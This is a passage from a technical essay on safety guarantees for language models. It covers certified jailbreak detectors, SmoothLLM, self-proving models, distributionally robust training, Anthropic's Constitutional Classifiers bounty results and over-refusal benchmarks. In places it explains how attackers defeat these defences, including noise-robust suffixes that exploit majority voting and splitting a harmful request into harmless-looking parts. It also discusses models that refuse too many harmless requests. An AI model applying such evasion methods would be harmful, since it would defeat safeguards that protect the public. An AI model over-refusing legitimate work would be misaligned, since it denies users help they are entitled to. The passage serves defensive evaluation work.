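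| Type of noise | Changes anywhere, GPT-4o | Length of suffix, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 2.00 tokens | 6.57 tokens |
| Replace tokens at random | 2.02 tokens | 6.41 tokens |
| Replace characters at random | 3.84 characters | 5.26 characters |

The abstract attributes the 6.41 tokens to GPT-4o, but the detailed results list this figure under Llama-3-8B.

Guarantees that cover changes anywhere in the request have little room for improvement on this dataset, because changing one word can turn "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", which a detector should allow. Chen and colleagues estimate that even human judgment would support guarantees covering an average of only 2.12 token changes.

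The suffix certificates cover far fewer tokens than most real attacks use. The attack in the same study used 20 tokens, and the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555. Adding noise by raising m from 0.25 to 0.5 extends the guarantee from 6.57 tokens to 12.35. At m = 1 the guarantee has no limit, but only because the detector ignores the suffix, even if the suffix changes the meaning of the request.

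A long certificate also requires a very low threshold for blocking prompts. With m = 0.25, the share of noisy copies guaranteed to look harmful after an attacker adds seven tokens is at most 0.25⁷, or about 0.006%, so the software has to block a prompt when as few as one copy in 16,000 looks harmful. Measuring such a small share takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt, and a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless copy in 10,000 would block ordinary users. Chen and colleagues wrote the detector's instructions so that it flagged none of the normal requests in their tests.

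These certificates apply only to the detector. Chen and colleagues also describe how to certify the model's answers, but warn that the resulting bound may be too weak to be practical. Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of a request that the detector already recognizes as harmful. The method therefore depends on choosing a distance between texts, which is also a difficulty for adversarial training and Wasserstein sets.

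### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes N copies of a prompt and replaces a fixed share of the characters in each with random ones. The language model then answers every copy. A majority vote over the answers decides whether the attack has worked, and the user receives one of the answers that agree with the vote.

The original guarantee relies on an assumption about the attack. An attack suffix is "k-unstable" if it always fails once at least k of its characters change. If a is the probability that the noise changes that many characters, the defence succeeds with probability at least

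Σ C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The formula is the chance that the attack fails on at least half of the copies.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters. Attacks did not suddenly stop working after a certain number of changes. For one type of attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k random changes was approximately

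0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which approaches 1.3% but never reaches zero. They therefore replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, under which an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the software changes 10% of all characters. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time. If ε is 5%, the attack therefore has at least a 0.95 · 0.98, or about 93%, chance of failing on any one copy. With ten copies, the defence should fail about once in 50,000 attempts, according to the formula.

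The new assumption describes the observed attacks better, but the guarantee now depends on those attacks. The formal definition applies to each suffix separately, while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose 95% of attacks always fail after six changes, and the other 5% still work after any change. The average gives ε = 5%, and the formula still gives a failure rate of one in 50,000. But the defence fails against every attack in that 5%, and an attacker can use one of them every time.

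The majority vote can even help such an attacker, because adding copies makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If an attack works on 60% of noisy copies, the defence holds about 25% of the time with 11 copies but 2% of the time with 101.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that attackers can't see the random changes or adapt their prompts to them within a single use of the defence. They also warn that the fitted curve may not hold for other attacks or models. A developer can use their formula to choose settings against known attacks, but this gives only an expected constraint over those attacks. Chen and colleagues' certificates instead hold for every attack within the stated number of changes.

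### Models that prove their answers

Another approach checks each answer instead of limiting the prompt. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer together with evidence that a separate program, the verifier, can check. They presented the work at the 2025 NeurIPS conference under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

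The method builds on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a simple verifier. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects. Two different guarantees apply:

- *Soundness*: for every input x and every wrong answer y, no prover can get the verifier to accept y with a probability above s.
- *Verifiability*: for an input drawn from a given distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier with at least a stated probability.

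Soundness holds for every input and against any prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. It is a property of the verifier, so it doesn't depend on the model's training. Verifiability is an average over a distribution of inputs, so it can fall if that distribution changes.

Amit and colleagues demonstrate the method on greatest common divisors. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6, and the evidence is the integers −1 and 1, because −1 · 12 + 1 · 18 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both inputs. The wrong answer 3 has no such evidence, because every sum of multiples of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6. In this example, s is exactly zero.

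They trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. *Transcript learning* uses examples of evidence that the verifier accepted. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts its own attempts. The annotated version of transcript learning also shows the model intermediate steps of the calculation:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with accepted evidence |
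|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After basic transcript learning, more than a third of the answers were correct but lacked valid evidence. The user would have to discard these answers or ask again.

A shift from P to Q therefore doesn't weaken this guarantee as it does the guarantees for typical prompts. An attacker may find inputs on which the model never produces valid evidence, which makes the system useless on those inputs, but the attacker can't get a wrong answer past the verifier more often than s allows. This limit holds even if the model is malicious, as long as the verifier remains secure.

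If s is above zero, repeated attempts matter again, but more rounds of questions can make s very small. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of two networks that a prover claims are different. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels of its points and asks the prover which network it was. If the networks are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and the probability of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million.

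Producing the evidence is often the hard part. Shu and colleagues tested ten recent models on 100 such tasks, including formal mathematics and program verification. The verifier accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's evidence on an average of 62 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra's on about 41. Both models sometimes found the right method but made mistakes with the protocol or their tools. These rates depend on the tasks, which Shu and colleagues chose to be difficult but feasible within a time limit.

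### Which safety properties can a program check?

Interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The main obstacle to using them for safety is therefore defining the desired property precisely enough for a program to check, rather than computing power.

Safety can be proved for every prompt for some risks from AI agents. A program can check that a payment stays below a limit or that an agent writes only to permitted files. With suitable evidence, a verifier can also confirm that software meets a formal specification. The guarantee holds for any prompt if the system can't act without the verifier's approval. But it covers only what is in the specification, so a program that meets an incomplete specification may still be dangerous.

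Preventing jailbreaks usually means ensuring that no answer helps someone cause serious harm. Whether an answer does so depends on what the reader already knows and intends to do, and on what else is available. No formal definition captures all of this. A developer could instead prove that no answer contains a phrase from a fixed list, but a model can give the same dangerous information in other words.

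Proving that an answer is correct also doesn't show that it is safe to give. If an attacker asks a model for the secret factors of an encryption key, a verifier can easily confirm the answer by multiplying them, which would assure the attacker that the stolen key works. Self-proving models protect users against wrong answers, but many safeguards are meant to prevent correct answers to dangerous questions.

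A developer could replace the verifier with a model that judges harm, but this loses the formal guarantee. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-written verifiers, and investigates learned verifiers instead. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model used as a verifier may accept a flawed argument or reject a valid one, especially on topics near the limit of its abilities. The paper therefore measures how well the checks separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, without claiming formal soundness.

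Human verifiers have similar limits. Zhang and Sedoc's theory of proofs between people and language models, described in *Trust but Verify*, requires a person who can confirm valid answers and find errors before getting too tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a later work from the same research, acknowledges that the earlier guarantees assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds. An attacker could look for answers that mislead the person or model doing the checking, so the developer would again need to know how often the checks fail on the worst prompts.

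## What does worst-case protection cost ordinary users?

A model that refuses every prompt is easy to prove safe, so a proof or a low attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness. Ordinary users lose out when a safeguard refuses a legitimate request or makes an answer worse, and someone has to pay for the computing power it uses. Developers have greatly reduced these losses and the computing expense since 2025. But some of the loss to users would remain even with a perfect filter, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another.

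### When a student and an attacker send the same text

Suppose 990 students and 10 attackers ask a model exactly the same question about a toxin every day. The model receives only the text, so it can't treat the two groups differently. If it answers with probability p, it helps 990 · p students and 10 · p attackers on average, and no choice of p changes the ratio of 99 to 1. Answering at random may favour the attackers, because they are more likely to keep trying. When p is 0.5, someone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer.

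Answering does more good than harm if the damage an attacker can do with the answer is less than 99 times the answer's value to a student. This is probably the case for a question about household chemicals but not for one about a nerve agent. An every-prompt constraint does not include this comparison. If the answer counts as harmful, p can be at most ε, regardless of how many students want it.

Most attacks differ from ordinary requests, and the total variation distance shows how much a filter can gain from the difference. For any refusal rule,

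share of attacks refused − share of ordinary requests refused ≤ TV,

where TV is the distance between P, the distribution of ordinary prompts, and A, the distribution of attackers' prompts. A rule reaches this limit by refusing exactly those requests that are likelier under A than under P. If the distance is 0.9, a filter that stops 95% of attacks has to refuse at least 5% of ordinary requests. If everyone sends the same text, the distance is zero, and the filter has to refuse the same share of users as of attackers.

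A large distance between P and A weakens the guarantees over typical prompts but makes filtering easier. The distance can also grow if the system has information beyond the prompt's text. Suppose 900 of the 990 students can prove they belong to a university, and one of the 10 attackers fakes that proof. If the model answers only these people, it helps 900 students and one attacker.

### What a larger ambiguity set costs

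In the constrained form of DRO, the developer maximizes average usefulness while keeping H(Q) ≤ ε for every distribution Q in the ambiguity set. Each distribution added to the set adds a constraint, so the best achievable average usefulness either stays the same or falls.

How quickly it falls depends on how well the model can separate safe requests from dangerous ones. Suppose a developer can distinguish only three types of prompt:

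| Type of prompt | Share of traffic | Chance that an answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 99% | 0% |
| Sensitive | 0.9% | 1% |
| High-risk | 0.1% | 20% |

The developer chooses what share of each type to refuse, and average harm must stay below 0.001 even if some prompts become up to M times as likely. The following choices refuse as few prompts as possible:

| Density ratio up to M | High-risk prompts refused | Sensitive prompts refused | All prompts refused |
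|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 30 | 100% | 63% | 0.67% |
| 100 | 100% | 89% | 0.90% |
| No limit | 99.5% | 90% | 0.91% |

Ordinary users lose little from protection against moderate shifts, because the developer can get it by refusing the few high-risk prompts. Most of their loss comes between M = 10 and M = 100, when the model also has to start refusing sensitive questions. Beyond M = 100, their loss barely grows, even if the constraint must hold for every prompt.

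A refusal rate of 0.9% is an average over all users, and the rate for some of them can be much higher. A toxicologist or a security researcher may have most of their questions refused, while someone who only asks about the weather never notices the safeguard.

How much ordinary users lose also depends on the model. If better training reduced the chance of a harmful answer to a sensitive prompt from 1% to 0.1%, the model could answer all of those prompts and still meet the every-prompt constraint. It would then refuse only about 0.1% of all traffic.

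### When robust training makes no difference

Training a model for robustness doesn't always make it more robust. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. This matters for language models because many safeguards are classifiers that label a conversation as harmful or harmless.

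The result concerns f-divergence sets, a family that includes the KL and chi-square sets. An f-divergence is the average under P of f(Q(x)/P(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The function f(u) = u · ln u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = (u − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. The distributions in these sets can't give weight to examples that P lacks.

Classification errors are all-or-nothing, so the worst case again depends only on the ordinary average. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of the training distribution, its worst error rate is the largest q that satisfies

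e · f(q/e) + (1 − e) · f((1 − q)/(1 − e)) ≤ r,

where r is the radius of the set. For a KL radius of 0.5 nats, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst case of about 50%, and 20% gives about 66%. Using the robust error rate to choose between classifiers therefore leads to the same choice as using the ordinary one, unless the worst case is 100% for both and they tie.

In training, programs usually replace the error rate with a smoother loss that is easier to minimize. Hu and colleagues show that the problem can persist, but they need stronger assumptions:

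- The classifier can be any function, and the developer knows the training distribution exactly.
- The function f is differentiable.
- The loss belongs to a class that includes the common logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses.

Under these conditions, at least one solution to robust training makes the same predictions as the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution.

Another theorem covers finite data and realistic models, including neural networks, that output a single number. Any point where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, without generally making it more robust in terms of errors.

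Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can still be useful for language models despite the theorems. When the quantity of interest is the harm probability h(x), which can take any value between 0 and 1, DRO can favour a model that spreads its harm evenly across prompts. But a developer who trains a harm filter using DRO with a KL uncertainty set, then judges it by its number of mistakes, may get little more than an ordinary filter that is too sensitive to bad labels.

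### Less pessimistic sets

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the opponent's freedom to reweight every example separately. Their solution is a set built from groups, like the one described earlier, but with a radius that limits how far the group sizes can change. For a chi-square set with a small radius, the worst error rate is

e + √r · √(Σ p_g · (e_g − e)²),

where p_g is the share of group g and e_g is its error rate. The second term measures how unevenly the errors fall on the groups.

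Two classifiers can each be wrong 10% of the time across ten equally large groups but distribute their errors differently. The first has a 10% error rate in every group, while the second is always wrong in one group and always right in the rest. With r = 0.5 and no groups, the worst-case error rate is 31% for both. With groups, it stays at 31% for the second but falls to 10% for the first, because the opponent can no longer single out the first classifier's errors. Minimizing the worst case in training therefore favors the first classifier.

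Hu and colleagues tested this on eight classification tasks with simple linear models, a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of the data. In these four tasks, the groups were the classes that the model had to predict. The figures are percentages of errors:

| Task | Ordinary error: ordinary training / DRO / grouped DRO | Worst case over groups: ordinary training / DRO / grouped DRO |
|---|---|---|
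| Income from census data | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| Handwritten or printed letters | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3 | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5 |
| Phishing websites | 6.1 / 6.4 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 8.2 / 6.5 |
| Satellite images | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |

DRO without groups increased the ordinary error on all eight tasks and improved the worst case on only two. Grouped DRO usually increased the ordinary error too, but it improved the worst case. For census data, it made 3.4 more errors per 100 ordinary cases and 11.3 fewer per 100 in the worst case. The loss of ordinary accuracy varied a great deal. For phishing websites, the worst case improved with no loss of ordinary accuracy, while for satellite images, ordinary accuracy fell by 7 points and the worst case didn't improve.

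By choosing the radius r, the developer decides how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the ordinary error and the unevenness term on held-out data, then adjusting r until the balance between them is acceptable. This is a practical way to set the trade-off, but it can't show whether attackers will stay within the radius or the chosen groups.

Later work removes implausible distributions in other ways. A Wasserstein set large enough to contain the true distribution may also contain many irrelevant ones, and preparing for those makes decisions too cautious. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) addresses this problem for data that consist of independent parts by building a small set for each part and combining the sets.

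Using independent sets can require far less data. If 100 dimensions form 50 independent pairs, the radius of each pair's set can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Halving the radius then takes four times as many samples, instead of the 10³⁰ times mentioned earlier for a single set. The confidence levels multiply, so if each of the 50 sets contains the truth with 99.9% confidence, they all do with about 95% confidence.

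Independence is a reasonable assumption for Chaouach and colleagues' examples, such as separate disturbances to several robots, but the words of a prompt depend heavily on one another. Like other ways of reducing estimation error, the method does not protect against attackers.

### Counting users and attackers separately

None of these sets distinguishes between a harmless change in the traffic and an attack. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, do so directly by giving attackers and legitimate users separate distributions. They rate a defence by

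(1 − w) · security + w · usefulness,

where w is the weight the developer puts on usefulness. One way to measure security is the share of attackers who fail throughout a session, and usefulness can be the share of user sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. If w is 0.5, blocking everything scores 0.5. A defence that stops 80% of attackers and interrupts 5% of users scores 0.875.

Unlike average harm over all traffic, this score doesn't improve just because more ordinary people use the model. Counting whole sessions also shows the effect of small error rates more clearly. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts would interrupt about 18% of sessions with 20 such prompts, if the errors were independent.

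To get realistic attacks, Pfister and colleagues built Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. They released 279,000 attacks from the game. The software can determine whether an attack succeeded by checking whether the player got the password. However, leaking a password is a much simpler failure than explaining how to build a weapon, and the score treats all successful attacks as equally severe.

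Defences inside the model, such as a system prompt that warns it about attacks, could also make its answers less useful without blocking any request. Counting only refusals would miss this loss, so Pfister and colleagues also suggest comparing the length of answers with and without the defence.

Pfister and colleagues found three ways to improve the balance between security and usability. A developer can restrict the application to a narrow purpose, combine several different filters, or use a defence that takes earlier messages in the session into account. When filters are combined, blocking a prompt whenever any filter flags it is the most secure rule, but the filters' false alarms add up. The researchers instead try every rule for combining a small number of filters and keep the one with the highest score.

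Earlier messages can help a system distinguish attackers from ordinary users even when both send the same text. If one person has just triggered the filter several times and another hasn't, the system can refuse the first and answer the second. An attacker can get around this by starting a new session or opening another account, but that takes effort that ordinary users don't have to make.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

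The best public measurements of the cost of a strong defence concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden topics, uses language models to generate examples of both, and trains filters on them. The 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes several versions with very different costs:

| Version | Test | Result | Refusals of real traffic |
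|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Improved version for the same topics | A sample of the attacks on the prototype | Fewer successes than against the prototype | About 1.74% |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only | Automatically generated attacks | Success rate down from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |

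The system that withstood thousands of hours of attacks refused almost half of all traffic, which made it unusable in practice. The well-known 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals was measured on a different system. It amounts to 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions related to chemistry. The chemical weapons version also needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone.

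Anthropic invited 405 people to try to jailbreak the prototype, of whom about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions, so the prototype still let some harmful information through.

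A public demonstration in February 2025 had less favourable results. The participants who passed at least one level spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a system that guarded information about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the participants received quick feedback from an automatic grader, which real attackers wouldn't have, and that the company didn't repair the filters during the contest.

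For the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic made three main changes. The filter now reads each answer together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognize. A first filter that needs little computation checks all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a second filter that needs more. The first filter is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the language model has already produced while writing its answer. In an example based on an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter.

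Anthropic had people attack each stage of this work:

| System | Compute overhead, relative to the previous generation's | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
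| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is the final system's overhead as a share of the previous generation's, not the extra computing power the system needs. If the previous overhead was about 23.7%, the new one is about 0.8%, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's own estimate of 1%.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the previous generation refused only 0.073% of traffic when measured again in the same study, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. Both rates are low enough for everyday use.

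The evidence on security is good but not conclusive. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. If the final system were no more secure than its predecessor, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 3.7 of these on average, with about a 12% chance of uncovering one or none. The testers and some of the questions also changed between systems. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two filters in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

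The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is 500 refusals per million requests, though some of the refusals may have been justified. If those million requests included 5,000 questions about chemistry and biology, and all 500 refusals were of those questions, the system would have refused 10% of them. So the system could seriously inconvenience scientists even with a low overall refusal rate. The rate is also specific to this system and the topics it covers.

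### Similar protection at different prices

*RefusalBench*, a test with questions about biological research, provides strong evidence that a model can reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

The total variation distance limits how much the two refusal rates can differ. The difference is at least 92 percentage points for Grok 4.20 and at most 9 for Kimi K2.6. Both models received the same prompts, so the prompts can't have made Kimi's wrongful refusals unavoidable.

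*FORTRESS* (2025) shows a similar pattern for prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards. It scores each model on the risk of its answers to those prompts and on over-refusal of 500 harmless ones. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 12.96 and refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly higher risk score, 16.01, but refused only 7.42%. These models are now old, but their results show that a small difference in risk could come with a large difference in over-refusal.

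Good judgment about plain requests doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that Grok 4.5, a related model, was cheap to break. A fair comparison has to measure how models respond to harmless requests, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests that use a jailbreak.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released on 1 December 2026, combines four public tests with a new one that applies common attack techniques. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The company includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

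A single score still hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If refusals made up two thirds of the score, for example, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 72% of harmless ones would score 90, the same as a model with 90% on both. A hospital and the operator of a public chatbot might reasonably choose different models, so they need to see both rates.

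Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models on local computers without separate safety filters. This is realistic, since an attacker can download an open model and leave out the filters. However, a gap between two scores may reflect the filters around the models instead of the models' own training.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out cases where the right answer depends on context or judgment. This makes the scoring more reliable but excludes many of the requests for which over-refusal is hardest to avoid. On its *XSTest* page, Stanford AIMS Lab marks that older collection of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts as saturated, so it no longer does much to distinguish the best models from one another.

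### Requests with more than one legitimate answer

The large differences between models, and between successive versions of the same defence, show that developers can avoid most wrongful refusals of clearly harmless requests. But better filters don't help when people with different intentions send the same text, which can be quite ordinary. For a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs queries with both harmless and malicious reasons for asking, and one of the queries is how companies can protect their innovations.

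Partial answers can reduce the loss. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the safety of the model's output, rather than teaching the model to either help fully or refuse. Its graders classify users' intentions as harmless, unclear or malicious. Their four-point helpfulness scale gives an outright refusal 1 and a partial answer or useful alternative 3. A student could then learn how a toxin affects the body without receiving instructions for making it.

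Partial answers can be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that general answers to ambiguous requests can still reveal useful mechanisms or weak points. It also scored models on sets of three related prompts, and these scores were consistently lower than the average over single prompts because a model could do well on average and still handle one of the three badly.

If a model judges a prompt by its text alone and gives only a partial answer, a legitimate researcher loses the same details as an attacker. To avoid that, the system needs information from outside the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) therefore argues for deciding what to answer partly by who is asking, and stresses that this information must be hard to manipulate. It also warns against answering every ambiguous question, because attackers can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking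 ones.

Verification has its own drawbacks. A university laboratory can probably prove what it does, while an independent researcher or a student in a country without a suitable registry may not be able to. Users also give up some privacy, and attackers can steal a verified account. How much of this is acceptable depends on how much damage a wrong answer could do.

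## Which kind of requirement suits which harm?

A rude reply and working instructions for a biological weapon are both harmful answers, and h(x) doesn't distinguish between them. A developer who applies one limit to both will either allow far too much help with weapons or put enormous effort into preventing insults. The right kind of requirement depends on the damage, who might try to cause it and whether anyone would notice.

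### Arguments for worst-case requirements

Developers can learn from most failures. If a chatbot insults people, for example, they complain and the developer retrains it. But a catastrophe may leave no chance to correct anything, so a good record up to that point is worth little.

A limit on average harm can in principle account for catastrophes by giving them a huge harm score. If a rude reply counts as 1 and a mass-casualty attack as a billion, a limit of 0.001 allows at most one answer in a trillion to lead to such an attack. But no developer can run the trillions of tests needed to confirm that rate, so they need other evidence that the model meets the limit.

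An intelligent opponent is another reason to plan for the worst case. If half the options are safe, a random choice will be safe half the time, but an opponent who can choose will pick an unsafe one every time.

Worst-case assumptions also help when nobody knows the true distribution. Cryptographers usually assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper. A method that is secure under this assumption stays secure however common eavesdroppers are, while a method designed for easier conditions may not. The assumption also simplifies the problem, because nobody has to estimate that frequency.

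Unlikely failures can add up. If a system can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

These arguments lead to different replies when someone calls a failure far-fetched. If the worry is an opponent, it doesn't matter that the failure would rarely happen by chance. If the worry is that we don't know what prompts users send, good data about real traffic could justify a milder assumption. If the worry is that risks add up, the reply depends on how many similar failures are possible.

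### When the worst case is the wrong target

A pure worst-case criterion can fail to distinguish safer models from more harmful ones. If every useful model has at least one prompt that always yields a harmful answer, they all have a worst-case probability of harm of 1. Only a model that refuses nearly everything does better. A useful model with an acceptable worst case is much harder to find and may not exist.

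Searching for failures and fixing them doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds of searching in total to find a model's first N failures. The developer would find 16 failures in the first day and only 8 more in the rest of the year. A million attackers who each searched for a year would together find about 20 that the developer missed. Real failures don't follow this exact rule, but the example shows how the public could keep finding failures after the developer has almost stopped finding any.

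Some researchers who want worst-case guarantees therefore require only that a model never give an answer that a competent overseer would recognize as catastrophic, rather than that it do well on every input. Their main concern is a model that skilfully pursues a goal nobody intended. They regard failures that an outside attacker exploits as closer to ordinary security flaws, which developers may not be able to eliminate and may not need to. On this view, the strongest demands for worst-case safety don't automatically apply to jailbreaks.

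For frequent, minor failures, the worst case can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a mildly rude reply to each prompt, while another is rude only in response to one elaborate prompt that hardly anyone sends. The worst-case harm probability is 0.01 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the first looks safer. But with 10 million prompts a day, the first gives about 100,000 rude replies daily and the second almost none. Total harm is the number of replies times the average harm per reply, so the developer should limit the average.

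### Matching the requirement to the harm

The following table shows where each of the five kinds of requirement fits best:

| Requirement | Suitable harm | Attackers | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Minor, frequent and reversible, such as rude replies | Few, or with little to gain | Complaints and random samples |
| Tail | Serious for a few users, such as bad advice in a medical emergency | None, since the dangerous prompts occur in ordinary use | Repeated sampling of answers to unusual prompts |
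| Distributionally robust | Harm that may be concentrated in a known group, such as speakers of one language | People who reuse known techniques | Separate samples for each group |
| Every-prompt | Harm that a program can define exactly, such as an unauthorized payment | Anyone who can send prompts | An automatic check before the system acts |
| Effort-bounded | Catastrophic or irreversible harm with no exact definition | Determined people with a stated budget and level of access | Often only after the misuse, if at all |

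The choice depends on how easily violations can be checked as well as how severe the harm is. A wrong payment is usually less serious than an attack with a weapon, and the bank can often reverse it. An every-prompt constraint still suits wrong payments, because a program can check each payment with certainty and little computation.

A developer can correct a mistake in time only if it is detected soon enough. Users notice rude replies at once, but an attacker who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it. If the filters also miss the conversation, the developer sees nothing unusual. Protection against such harm therefore has to prevent the first breach, or at least leave enough time to find it before anyone can use the answers.

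Which safeguards matter depends on how attackers can access the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that a developer hosts, where the developer can filter conversations, ban accounts and fix weaknesses. If attackers can download the model, the developer would have to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data or remove it from the model later. Clymer and colleagues note that the same knowledge often has legitimate uses, and that researchers have found ways around current removal methods.

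### Rude replies and biological weapons

For rude replies, a developer could adopt this requirement:

*Each month, at most 1 in 1,000 answers to real users contains an insult that the user didn't ask for, and at most 1 in 200 in any of the ten most common languages.*

To test it, people rate 10,000 random answers from the month's traffic, plus 2,000 in each language. The model passes if they find at most four insults in each sample, because five would be too many to show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. A model that is rude once in 1,000 answers would usually fail. To pass the 10,000-answer test 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1 in 5,000.

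This is an expected constraint with an extra limit for each group. Because the samples come from actual traffic, they also reflect changes in what users send.

Help with a biological weapon needs a different kind of requirement:

*An attacker without specialist training who has $30,000, spends 200 hours and uses only the public service has at most a 10% chance of getting detailed answers to three quarters of a secret set of weapon-related requests. Within a week of learning of a technique that achieves this, the developer blocks it or stops giving detailed answers in biology.*

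The developer could hire 30 professional testers for 200 hours each and pass the model only if all of them fail. The developer could then say with 95% confidence that such a tester has a less than 9.5% chance of success, and an untrained attacker should do worse. This assumes the testers work independently. If they all learned the same methods, 30 failures are much weaker evidence. The developer can test the one-week deadline with a practice drill.

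A 10% chance of someone getting the answers may seem high for a weapon, but reducing it to 1% would take about 300 testers and 60,000 hours, roughly 20 times as long as people spent attacking the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Getting the answers is only one step towards an attack, so the 10% isn't the probability of a disaster.

Swapping the two requirements would make little sense. A limit of 1 in 1,000 answers would allow a service with 10 million prompts a day to give 10,000 answers about weapons daily. Testing by experts for 6,000 hours would waste money if it only protected people who had spent days trying to get a chatbot to insult them.

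### From attackers' effort to expected harm

The weapons requirement doesn't specify how much harm a 10% chance of success would cause. Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), show how a developer could estimate this. They wrote an example safety case for an imaginary assistant that could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

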